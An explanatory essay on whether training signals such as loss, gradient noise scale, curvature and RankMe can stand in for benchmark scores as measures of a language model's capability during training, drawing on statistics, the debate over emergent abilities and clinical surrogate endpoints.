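# Measuring a Model's Capability from Training Signals Instead of Benchmarks

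## Capabilities, benchmark scores and training signals

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which are set during training. Developers usually test what a finished model can do with a benchmark, a fixed list of questions, and report the share it answers correctly. The benchmark is separate from training and is run on a copy of the model, either after training ends or while it is paused. Training also produces its own measurements at every step, such as the error on the latest piece of text and the size of the latest adjustment to the model's numbers. Researchers would like to know whether any of these measurements can replace the benchmark, so that they could tell how capable a model is while it is still training. Theory gives partial answers, and much of the experimental evidence comes from recent preprints by small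 teams working with small models.

### How a training run works

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, which together form a vector, θ. A language model processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words), and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training starts from random parameters and repeats a short cycle thousands or millions of times.

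The cycle begins with a batch, a sample of the training text. The model predicts every next token in the batch, and the training program looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty for that token is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 1.39 for one quarter and 4.61 for one hundredth. The average penalty is the loss, or cross-entropy. A loss of 2.0 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens is about 13.5%.

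The program then works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter that gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew. The update moves the parameters a small distance the other way. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, write step *k* as

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, M\,\big(\nabla L(\theta_k) + \xi_k\big)$$

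The learning rate η sets the length of the step, and *M* rescales the step separately for each parameter. The theory holds *M* fixed, but Adam, the optimizer family used to train most language models, continually updates it from a running average of past squared gradients. The term ξ is noise that arises because each batch is only a sample of the data. The batch's gradient therefore differs from the gradient of the full loss by a random amount, whose variance is inversely proportional to the batch size *B*.

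Because Adam carries those running averages from step to step, the parameters alone do not determine how training continues. The full state of a run also includes the optimizer's memory and the position in the data and the schedule. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one step, and resuming the run faithfully also requires the optimizer's memory. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the open model OLMo 2, one middle stage resumed from a checkpoint with its optimizer state and ran for 23,852 updates on batches of 512 × 4,096 tokens. It saved a new checkpoint every 1,000 updates, or about every 2.1 billion tokens.

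Most of the computing goes into pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict general text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. These stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs for the 32-billion-parameter model, and post-training took roughly nine more. Post-training began with fine-tuning on example answers, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is updated to make those with high rewards more likely.

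The loss measures different things at different stages of training. In the OLMo 2 study, the fine-tuning loss counted only the tokens of the assistant's answers, while the reinforcement learning objective came from rewards on 16 responses to each of 48 prompts. A loss of 1.2 in pretraining therefore means something different from a loss of 1.2 in reinforcement learning, and anyone who uses the loss as a signal has to justify it separately at each stage.

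### The ability, the test and the reading

A model's capability at a narrow task, such as adding two three-digit numbers, is the probability that it succeeds on a question drawn at random from all such questions under fixed conditions. Here the conditions are a plain-text question, one attempt and no calculator. For a model with parameters θ, we write this probability as *C*(θ). It has a definite value whether or not anyone measures it. Allowing ten attempts or a calculator would define a different function of θ.

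A benchmark score estimates *C*(θ) from a finite list of questions. If the true success rate is 50% and the list has 200 questions, the score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points from chance alone. A longer list reduces this error, but not errors from, for example, a confusing prompt format or questions that leaked into the training text. Research papers often use a score in place of the capability itself. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts the results of fine-tuning and uses test accuracy after full training as the "ground-truth" score, which is sensible for that purpose. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) dates the arrival of a capability to the first of three consecutive checkpoints with at least 50% accuracy, and presents this as a practical choice.

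A training signal is a quantity that the training program can compute from the run itself. The signal and the capability both depend on θ, so one may be informative about the other. However, θ has billions of entries and a signal is usually a single number, so many different models share the same signal value, and they need not have the same capability. For example, two models could reach the same loss on mixed text, one by predicting the legal documents well and the other by predicting the computer code well. Inferring a capability from a signal therefore requires further conditions on how the two are related across recipes, where a recipe is the data, architecture, optimizer and settings of a run.

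### The main signals

In the table, *G* is the gradient averaged over the data, and Σ is the covariance of the per-example gradients. *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The σ's are the singular values of a matrix of the model's internal activations, with one row per input.

| Signal | Formula | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | average of $-\ln p$ over the batch | none; every step computes it |
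| Validation loss | the same average on text outside the training set | forward passes over that text |
| Gradient norm | $\lVert G\rVert$, in practice for one batch | next to none |
| Gradient signal-to-noise ratio | $\lvert\text{mean}\rvert/\text{standard deviation}$ of each gradient entry across batches, averaged over entries | storage for a sample of entries |
| Gradient noise scale | $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/\lVert G\rVert^2$ | next to none on several GPUs; many extra backward passes on a saved checkpoint |
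| Curvature | largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ of $H$ | up to hundreds of second-derivative passes |
| Effective rank (RankMe) | $\exp\big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\big)$ with $p_k=\sigma_k/\sum_j \sigma_j$ | a forward pass over hundreds or thousands of inputs, and a matrix decomposition |

Suppose a model has two parameters and its gradients on four training examples are (1, 0), (5, 0), (1, 8) and (5, 8). The average gradient is (3, 4), so the gradient norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. The first entry has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and the second has mean 4 and standard deviation 4, so their ratios of mean to standard deviation are 1.5 and 1. The signal-to-noise ratio is the average of these, 1.25. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, use this definition with batches in place of single examples, on a sample of up to 200,000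 parameters and at most 40 batches per pass through the data.

The noise scale is the sum of the variances, 4 + 16 = 20, divided by the squared norm, 25, which gives 0.8. Suppose that further training shrinks the average gradient to (0.3, 0.4) while the variances stay the same. The norm falls to 0.5 and the signal-to-noise ratio to 0.125, both by a factor of ten, and the noise scale rises a hundredfold, to 80.

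The noise scale is a number of examples. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) derived that the best possible improvement from one step with batch size *B* is proportional to 1/(1 + noise scale/*B*). With a noise scale of 80, a batch of 80 examples achieves half the maximum progress per step, a batch of 8 about 9% and a batch of 800 about 91%. Their full formula for the noise scale contains the Hessian. The simple ratio in the table omits it under an assumption they call unrealistic, but in practice the two versions typically differed only by a small constant factor. The noise scale rose as the loss fell across their tasks.

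This number can be found without computing Σ. In the toy example, the four gradients have squared lengths 1, 25, 65 and 89, which average 45, while the squared length of their mean is 25. The difference, 20, is the scatter. When several GPUs share a batch, each holds the gradient of its own portion and all of them receive the average, so the gradients needed for both quantities are already available. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) logged the noise scale this way throughout 433 runs on images and text in *OpenGNS*. For saved OLMo checkpoints, *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) averaged the two quantities over 4,096 batches, using one GPU per checkpoint. The readings need careful interpretation because Aach and colleagues found that the noise scale of the same model on the same data changed by nearly a factor of ten when they multiplied the learning rate by 8 and by 16.

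Curvature matters because it interacts with the learning rate. For a one-parameter loss ½λθ² with curvature λ, the gradient is λθ, so a step with learning rate η changes θ to (1 − ηλ)θ. If λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In full-sized networks, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian corresponds to λ, and *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) showed experimentally that plain gradient descent usually operates with this eigenvalue close to 2/η.

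The largest Hessian eigenvalue is hard to measure in a large model. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet et al., 2026) reports that standard solvers can need hundreds of iterations and that fast attention code often lacks the second derivatives they use, which has limited most studies to networks of around ten million parameters. The paper's method instead searches along the update direction for the smallest step that raises the loss. This takes five or six forward passes, and the paper applies it to models of up to seven billion parameters. The method measures curvature only along the update direction, which can be well below the maximum curvature.

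RankMe measures how many directions a model's internal activations spread over. Its value is 1 if they all lie along one direction and *K* if they spread evenly over *K* directions. Singular values of 3 and 1, for example, make up 0.75 and 0.25 of their total and give a RankMe of about 1.75. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *RankMe* for image models trained without labels, whose loss is uninformative about quality. They used 25,600 inputs and warned against comparing runs that used different training methods, since rank is only one of the things that affect performance. Billa computed a version on 200 examples per task in a transformer with 405,000 parameters. This took about a second per checkpoint, as did the curvature, while the local learning coefficient (an estimate of the complexity of the current solution) took 11 seconds. Curvature becomes much more awkward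 to compute in large models, so these timings are a poor guide to relative computing time at scale.

### What it takes to be a variable during training

When we call a quantity a variable during training, we mean that it has three properties. It has a value at every step, even if nobody records it. The update rule, the schedule for settings such as the learning rate, or the stopping rule can depend on it. Its current value helps predict the next steps.

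Every backward pass yields the gradient norm. Many engineers cap it, as Zhou and colleagues did at 1.0 in their experiments. Under that cap, the gradient (3, 4) from the example, which has a norm of 5, would enter the update as (0.6, 0.8). The norm can also be used to estimate how much a step will lower the loss. Without the cap, a plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 should lower the loss by about 0.01 × 5² = 0.25, minus a correction that depends on the curvature.

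Training signals can inform a schedule written before a run or adjust one during it. Zhou and colleagues measured curvature early in language-model pretraining and found that it starts high and falls fast. They concluded that the learning rate should start small and that higher peak rates need proportionally longer warm-ups, which an engineer can plan before the run starts. The scheduler in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) instead adjusts the batch size during the run. It enlarges the batch as the parameters move away from their starting point, because that distance predicts how noisy the gradient will be.

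RankMe is a less clear case. It meets the first requirement because anyone can compute it at any step. However, no standard optimizer uses it, and experiments would have to show whether it predicts anything about later steps. The capability *C*(θ) also has a value at every step in principle, but nobody can observe it.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) advises engineers to settle design choices with many small test runs and to watch metrics that can tell two setups apart early. Benchmark scores often can't do this at small scale. Ettinger and colleagues note that small models can perform at chance level on some tasks, and they had to develop substitute metrics. To drop bad runs sooner, Luo and colleagues train for 100 steps, predict the final score from the loss, the gradients and properties of the data, and suggest launching the full run only if the prediction clears a threshold.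 Naik and colleagues make similar forecasts for small image classifiers but argue against ending a run based on a forecast without a person's review.

Theorists need the quantity for a different reason. A theory of training, like the update equation, expresses the next state in terms of the current one, so it can include a capability only once someone has written that capability as a function of quantities already in the equation.

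Measuring capability from training signals is hardest for people who monitor a run for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, because they want to know before the ability appears. Billa, an unaffiliated researcher who works mostly with small transformers, suggests that changes inside the model could be a basis for monitoring if they reliably came first. Someone monitoring a single large run also has to know what a reading means for that run, whereas an engineer comparing several runs can use a signal that only ranks training recipes correctly.

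## Why a benchmark score cannot serve as a variable during training

A variable during training has a value at every step, can enter the update rule or the schedule, and helps to predict later steps. A benchmark score does badly on all three, but the obstacles differ. Faster hardware would fix a score that takes too long to compute, but not one that leaves out part of what determines the run's future. Each objection therefore needs a separate answer, and most can be answered.

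### Cost and delay

A benchmark score exists only after someone has run the test. For questions that call for a written answer, the model must generate the answer one token at a time, and evaluators often sample several answers per question. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers per question from pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Their test portion of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, has about 14,000 questions, so scoring one checkpoint on it takes about 112,000 generated answers. They estimate that a conventional evaluation of one checkpoint takes about an hour.

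If training stops for an hour-long benchmark, the GPUs sit idle. If training continues while a copy of the model is tested, the score arrives late. In a run that makes one update per second, it describes a model 3,600 updates old. Developers therefore score a run at intervals and miss whatever happens between tests. This matters because an ability can appear, decline and later recover, as *Training, learning and inference* (Mian Wang, 2026) found in thirteen runs of nanoGPT, a small open-source language model.

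The hour an evaluation takes depends on the model, the test and the hardware. Liu, Lun and colleagues cut it to about three minutes with a small extra network that predicts success from the model's internal activations. Developers don't score a model at every step because scoring takes too long, but it might still be useful if it took no time.

### Right and wrong answers give no gradient

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question by picking the option with the highest probability. It gives the correct option 0.35 and a wrong one 0.40. An update that changes these to 0.36 and 0.39 improves the model, but the answer is still wrong and the score stays the same. The score changes only when the correct option overtakes the wrong one, and on a 200-question test it then jumps by half a percentage point. As a function of the parameters, the score is flat except at these jumps, where it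 has no gradient. A training program that used the score in place of the loss would therefore compute a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and the parameters would not change.

The underlying ability doesn't have this defect if the model samples its answers. Its success rate on a question *x* is then

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

where π is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives answer *y*, and *R* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each probability changes smoothly with θ, so the sum has a gradient, which reinforcement learning estimates from sampled answers and their rewards.

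However, the estimate needs some successes. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The success rate is *p*¹⁰, and its slope with respect to *p* is 10*p*⁹. At *p* = 0.3, the slope is 0.0002 and the model succeeds about once in 170,000 attempts. At *p* = 0.9, the slope is 3.9 and the model succeeds more than one time in three. The loss on the same answer is −10 ln *p*. Its slope is −33 at *p* = 0.3 and −11 at *p* = 0.9, so the loss gives a stronger training signal when the model is less accurate.

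A score obtained by counting correct answers cannot supply a gradient, but an engineer can still use it to control the training schedule. For example, the engineer can stop a run or lower the learning rate when the score has not risen for five readings. Either rule needs only the score's value.

### Exact match and sampling error

The ten-token answer also shows that a score can badly misrepresent steady progress, because the test in the table gives credit only when the whole answer matches.

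| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Exact match on ten tokens | Expected correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.0006% | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 2.8% | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 34.9% | 70 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 59.9% | 120 |

As the probability a model assigns to each correct token rises from 0.30 to 0.70, the loss per token falls by 0.85 but the benchmark score barely leaves zero. From 0.90 to 0.95, the loss falls by only 0.05 but the score rises by 25 points. At 0.50, a model would score exactly zero on a 200-question test about four times in five, and an observer could not tell it from a model that had learned nothing.

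Chance also adds error. With 200 questions and a 50% success rate, the standard error of a score is √(0.25/200), or 3.5 points, where 0.25 = 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of one question. If two checkpoints are each tested on their own 200 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5 points, so a real gain of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing the standard error of a single score to one point takes 2,500 questions. Giving both checkpoints the same questions and comparing the answers one by one also helps. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which this pairing made comparisons several times more powerful.

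The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they aren't, because several may cover the same material or the model may answer the same question repeatedly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that standard errors that account for such clusters could be more than three times the naive ones, which would turn 3.5 points into more than 10. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, re-analyzes a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant.

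Scores also vary between checkpoints of the same run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. They also trained ten copies of one model from different random starting parameters and ten with the data in different orders. The benchmarks on which the copies' scores differed most were largely those that varied most at the end of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86), so an engineer can estimate the noise without training the model again.

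Whether the noise matters depends on the size of the differences an engineer is looking for. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores among models trained on different data by how much scores fluctuated within a run. This ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often a benchmark ranked pairs of small models in the same order as the corresponding large ones. Neither the spread nor the fluctuation alone correlated much with that agreement. A noisy score can therefore be good enough for choosing between recipes, although it would be a poor basis for judging whether the last thousand updates helped.

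### Do abilities emerge, or only seem to?

The exact-match column stays flat and then climbs suddenly, and researchers have long disputed what causes this pattern. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that such abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the choice of metric produces the jump. In their mathematical model, the loss per token falls smoothly as a power of model size, and the probability of a correct token is exp(−loss). The probability of a correct answer is that number raised to the power of the answer's length in tokens, which makes the smooth improvement look sudden.

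"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric produces these jumps, using four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Exact-match scores jumped as the models grew. Counting the wrong tokens in the same outputs gave a smooth curve instead, and with more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. More than 92% of the published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, used one of two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match or multiple choice. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps disappeared when the paper replaced multiple-choice grading with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The paper also induced apparent emergence in image models by choosing harsh metrics.

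The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes the substitute metrics, using the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724 as an example. A model that answers 2724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. A smooth curve in token errors may therefore show that the output looks more like the right answer without showing that the model is learning to add. The survey also objects to the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence. Four models with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, which is below their threshold, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

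Other researchers have found sharp changes in metrics that have no threshold. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues re-scored checkpoints on MMLU and the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval. The probability of the correct option and the Brier score both began to improve once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value, just as accuracy did. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares addition models that differ only in their random seed, using a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The runs still fell into separate clusters. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous statistics of a small model, including word length and vocabulary, jumped together. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that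 the metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps. That seems right, so each claimed jump needs its own check. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends switching to a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

Smooth metrics are also limited in what they can show. For a user who needs all ten tokens of an answer to be right, the exact-match rate is the ability, and it rises from 3% to 60% as per-token accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.95. The smooth progress in per-token accuracy makes that rise easier to predict, but the user still experiences it. The dispute does establish that a score near zero is weak evidence that nothing is happening, and anyone who adjusts a run by its score will get little warning before an ability appears.

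### The score depends on how the evaluator builds the test

Adding questions to a benchmark does not remove every error in its score. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a score is an inference about a model's ability, and that evaluators should state the theory of capability behind it. Most evaluators report the percentage of correct answers, which amounts to assuming classical test theory, where an observed score is the true score plus a random error that averages zero.

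Item response theory, which test designers use for adaptive exams, gives a test-taker of ability *t* a probability σ(*at* − *b*) of answering a question correctly, where *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose a test has two questions, both with *b* = 0, the first with *a* = 2 and the second with *a* = 0.5. One model gets only the first question right, and another gets only the second right. Both score 50%, but the abilities that best fit their answers are about +0.86 and −0.86. Whether the models count as equally capable therefore depends on whether the evaluator uses percent correct or item response theory.

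Jo and Wilson also think that the random-error assumption fails for language models. They add terms to the equation for the wording of the question, settings such as the sampling temperature, and the surrounding context, each of which shifts the score systematically. A benchmark usually has one wording per question, so adding questions does not reveal how the model would do on other wordings. These shifts can also change during training, in which case they don't cancel out when two checkpoints are compared. For example, a model may learn halfway through a run to format its answers the way the grading program expects, and its score will then rise with no change in its arithmetic.

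Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds leaked test questions and wrong answer keys to the list, and notes that changing the names in arithmetic problems can shift a score drastically. Pooling many benchmarks to cancel out such problems introduces others. Kearns finds that the statistical methods psychologists use to extract abilities from many test scores tend to recover the model's size. An estimate that mostly tracks the number of parameters is little help within a single training run, where that number is fixed. His own method, which treats size separately, predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than existing scaling-law models did.

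Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what its designer intended. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends, among other things, that a test cover every important aspect of the ability and that its results agree with those of tests of similar abilities but not with those of other tests. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) favours the approach of the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who validated a test by checking whether its results relate to other measurements as a theory predicts. On this view, claiming that a benchmark measures reasoning requires a theory of which other abilities should improve along with reasoning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly argues that most of the capabilities benchmarks target are theoretical properties that a test can't measure directly. The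 same problem affects training signals, because a researcher who validates a signal against a benchmark score relies on every choice that went into the score.

The choice of questions also limits how much ability a benchmark can measure. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites signs of saturation on nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Its experiments cover 16 recent models and use only questions that each model had answered correctly, so their scores were identical. The models still clearly differed in ability. When another language model compared their written solutions in pairs, its judgements predicted ability on harder questions with 5.3 times less error than a baseline that gave every model the same value. The baseline was weak by construction, and similar judges set up on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

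### Equal scores, different futures

If all of this were fixed, and developers had a free, exact and perfectly valid score at every step, the score would describe what the model can do now. A variable during training must also help predict what comes next. In *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) give a short theorem about when a score can do that.

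Let *c*(*x*) be the list of a checkpoint's scores, for example in mathematics and code. Let *u* be a fixed episode of further training, such as a few updates on a particular dataset, and let *h* be its strength. The response of the checkpoint is the average change in its scores per unit of strength:

$$r(x,u)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,c(x\text{ after }u)\,]-c(x)}{h}$$

The average is over the randomness of training. Now take two checkpoints *x* and *x′* with equal scores, and a predictor that sees only the scores and the planned training. It receives the same input for both checkpoints, so it must make the same prediction *y* for both. The theorem states that its larger error is at least half the distance between the two responses:

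$$\max\{\lVert r-y\rVert,\ \lVert r'-y\rVert\}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\lVert r-r'\rVert$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality. Going from *r* to *r′* by way of *y* can't be shorter than going directly, so ‖*r* − *r′*‖ ≤ ‖*r* − *y*‖ + ‖*y* − *r′*‖. At least one term on the right must be at least half of the left side, because otherwise their sum would be less than the left side.

For example, two checkpoints, A and B, both score 60% in mathematics and 50% in code. After the same further training, A gains 6 points in mathematics and stays level in code, while B stays level in mathematics and loses 8 points in code. The responses are (6, 0) and (0, −8), and the distance between them is √(36 + 64) = 10. A predictor that uses only the scores must make the same prediction for both checkpoints, so it will be off by at least 5 for one of them. Its best choice is the midpoint, (3, −4), which is off by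 exactly 5 for both.

By the second half of the theorem, a predictor based on scores alone can be perfect if and only if all checkpoints with the same scores respond in the same way. Such a predictor gives the same prediction for equal scores, so if it is always right, the responses must also be equal. Conversely, if equal scores always lead to equal responses, one can build the predictor by looking up the response for each set of scores.

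Liu, Zhou and Wang disclose that AI tools helped draft their proofs, but this proof is short enough to check by hand. The theorem is very general and does not establish that checkpoints with equal scores and different responses exist. Copying a checkpoint and altering the optimizer's memory in one copy produces such a pair. The weights are identical, so both copies have the same true score on every possible benchmark. But Adam divides each gradient by the square root of its running average of past squared gradients. If that average is 1 for some weight in the first copy and 0.01 in the second, a gradient of 0.1 moves the weight ten times as far in the second copy (leaving aside Adam's other running average, of the gradients themselves).

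There is less evidence that checkpoints from ordinary runs, where nobody tampers with the optimizer's memory, also behave this way. Wang compared states from his thirteen runs that had similar accuracy, similar loss or the same step number, and found that they could go on to develop different abilities. His paper is a preprint about very small models, and because the matches were approximate, a more precise measurement might have told some of the states apart. Liu, Zhou and Wang reset the optimizer's memory before every test, so any difference had to come from the weights. Their short test updates predicted the responses of two unseen model families with less error than current capabilities did.

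The theorem's "capabilities" are losses with the sign reversed, computed on small sets of held-out examples. Its proof works for any quantity, including a percentage of correct answers. The same problem arises when two checkpoints have the same gradient norm or RankMe but respond differently. The result therefore counts against any summary that discards relevant parts of the state, including training signals that are continuous and take little compute to measure.

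### Scoring more often, on fewer questions, or through rewards

Scoring checkpoints more often makes ties between them rarer but does not eliminate them. Heineman and colleagues evaluated about 3,200 intermediate checkpoints from 20 models of a billion parameters, so frequent scoring is feasible at that size. It gives each checkpoint a history of scores, which can distinguish a checkpoint that is improving at mathematics from one that is declining, even if their current scores are equal. But the two copies in the optimizer example have the same history as well as the same score, and the theorem applies to them with the whole history in place of *c*.

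Smaller tests take less compute, which makes frequent scoring easier, but the scores are noisier. With 1,000 questions and a 50% success rate, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. Ettinger and colleagues started with subsets of 1,000 questions when they developed Olmo 3, then measured the noise and moved to full test sets where these were available. They dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. Carefully chosen questions can do better than a random subset. Heineman and colleagues found subsets with fewer than half the questions that had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full benchmark. They also recommend replacing accuracy with the loss on the correct answers where that improves the ratio, which makes the score very similar to a training signal.

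Reinforcement learning comes closest to using a score as a training variable, since the reward for each answer enters the update. But the average reward doesn't determine how the model changes. Suppose two models both earn a reward on half of their answers. One always succeeds on half of the prompts and never on the others, while the other succeeds half of the time on every prompt. A common form of reinforcement learning compares the answers to each prompt and favours the better ones. This gives the second model plenty to learn from but the first model nothing, because the first model's answers to any given prompt all earn the same reward.

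So it is too strong to say that a score can never be a variable during training. Evaluation that takes less compute would remove the delay, rewards can supply a gradient, continuous metrics and longer tests reduce the coarseness, and better test design can deal with much of the dependence on prompts and grading. These problems are serious today, but they are matters of compute and design. The remaining limit is that a score does not determine the state of a run. Even with frequent and exact measurement, two runs can have the same score and still respond differently to the same next training step.

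## The conditions under which a training signal can stand in for a capability

Training signals arrive sooner and show finer changes than benchmark scores, but a low loss is not the same as being able to add numbers or write code, so inferring one from the other needs a justification. Medical researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. A trial of a heart drug would ideally count deaths, but deaths take years to accumulate, so many trials measure something quicker, such as blood pressure. Statisticians call the quick measurement a surrogate endpoint and the outcome that matters to patients the true endpoint. In model training, the recipe corresponds to the treatment, a run to a patient, the signal to the surrogate endpoint, and the capability to the true endpoint.

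A signal may have to meet up to seven conditions, depending on its use: availability, screening off, invariance, a stable link function, lead, few false alarms and reliability under optimization. No single source gives this list, which combines medical statistics, work on what data can identify, and ordinary reasoning about alarms.

### Availability

A signal is available at step *t* if someone can compute it at that step using only the weights, the optimizer state, the batches so far and held-out text.

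A signal meant to predict an ability must use only data available at the time of the prediction, which is easy to forget when analyzing a finished run. Suppose a researcher smooths a loss curve by averaging each point with the 500 steps before it and the 500 after it. The smoothed curve bends at step 8,000, and an ability appears at step 8,200. The bend seems to come first, but nobody could have computed it before step 8,500, when the ability was already there. Dividing the loss by its final value or choosing an alarm threshold after looking at the whole run causes the same problem.

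### Screening off

Suppose an observer knows the value *s* of the signal. Screening off holds if learning the recipe *r* as well would not change what the observer should believe about the capability *C*:

$$P(C \mid s, r) = P(C \mid s)$$

The idea comes from Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. He defined a surrogate as a measurement for which a test of "the treatments do not differ" is also a valid test of the same hypothesis about the true endpoint. He then looked for conditions that would make this work. Let λ be the rate at which patients reach the true endpoint at time *t*, let *S*(*t*) be the history of the surrogate up to that time, and let *x* be the treatment. His two main conditions are

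$$\lambda(t;\,S(t),x)=\lambda(t;\,S(t)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda(t;\,S(t))\neq\lambda(t)$$

The first condition is that once the doctor knows the surrogate's history, knowing the treatment adds no information about the patient's risk. The second is that the surrogate's history provides some information about that risk.

The risk under a treatment is the average of the risks for each surrogate history, weighted by how often the treatment produces that history. If the risk for a given history is the same under every treatment, two treatments can differ in risk only by producing different histories. Researchers who find no difference in the surrogate can therefore conclude that the true endpoint does not differ either.

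Concluding that two recipes differ in average accuracy because their losses differ also requires assuming, as Prentice had to, that the effects of those differences don't cancel out. Suppose accuracy falls linearly as loss rises. One recipe always ends at a loss of 2.0, and another ends at 1.9 or 2.1 with equal probability. Both have the same average accuracy, even though their losses are distributed differently.

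Loss can fail to screen off the training recipe from accuracy, even when it predicts accuracy perfectly within each recipe. Suppose a model's accuracy in percent is 90 − 20 × loss under recipe A and 83 − 20 × loss under recipe B. An engineer trains one model with each recipe and gets a loss of 2.0 for A and 1.9 for B. The engineer picks B because its loss is lower, but B scores 45% and A scores 50%.

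Switching from A to B lowers the loss by 0.1, which raises accuracy by 2 points, but it also lowers accuracy by 7 points for reasons unrelated to the loss, a net drop of 5 points. B is the better choice only if its loss is more than 0.35 below A's. In a medical trial, the 7-point drop would correspond to an effect that bypasses the surrogate, such as the toxicity of a drug that shrinks tumours.

Measuring the loss more precisely would not help, because at a loss of exactly 2.0 an A model scores 50% and a B model 43%. Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026) prove this more generally in *Task-Aware Identifiability*. If two states produce the same distribution of observations but differ in the property of interest, no procedure that uses only those observations can tell the states apart, however many observations there are. If the two states are equally likely, the best possible guess is wrong half the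 time. Adding a second signal that distinguishes A from B, such as the loss on code alone, might restore screening off for the pair. Prentice similarly suggested adding measurements to a surrogate that fails on its own.

A surrogate can also be too coarse. Prentice considered using a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer in place of death from breast cancer in trials of mammography. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of the disease, but narrow enough that women with the diagnosis have the same risk whether or not they had screening. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. A yes-or-no signal such as "the loss is below 2.0" has a similar problem, because one recipe may typically produce models just below 2.0 and another may produce models far below it.

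Whether a signal screens off the recipe depends on which recipes an engineer compares. Prentice thought blood pressure might work as a surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, a loss that screens off the learning rate may not screen off the mixture of training data, because changing the mixture changes which skills contribute to a given average loss. Every claim that a signal screens off the recipe should therefore list the recipes it covers.

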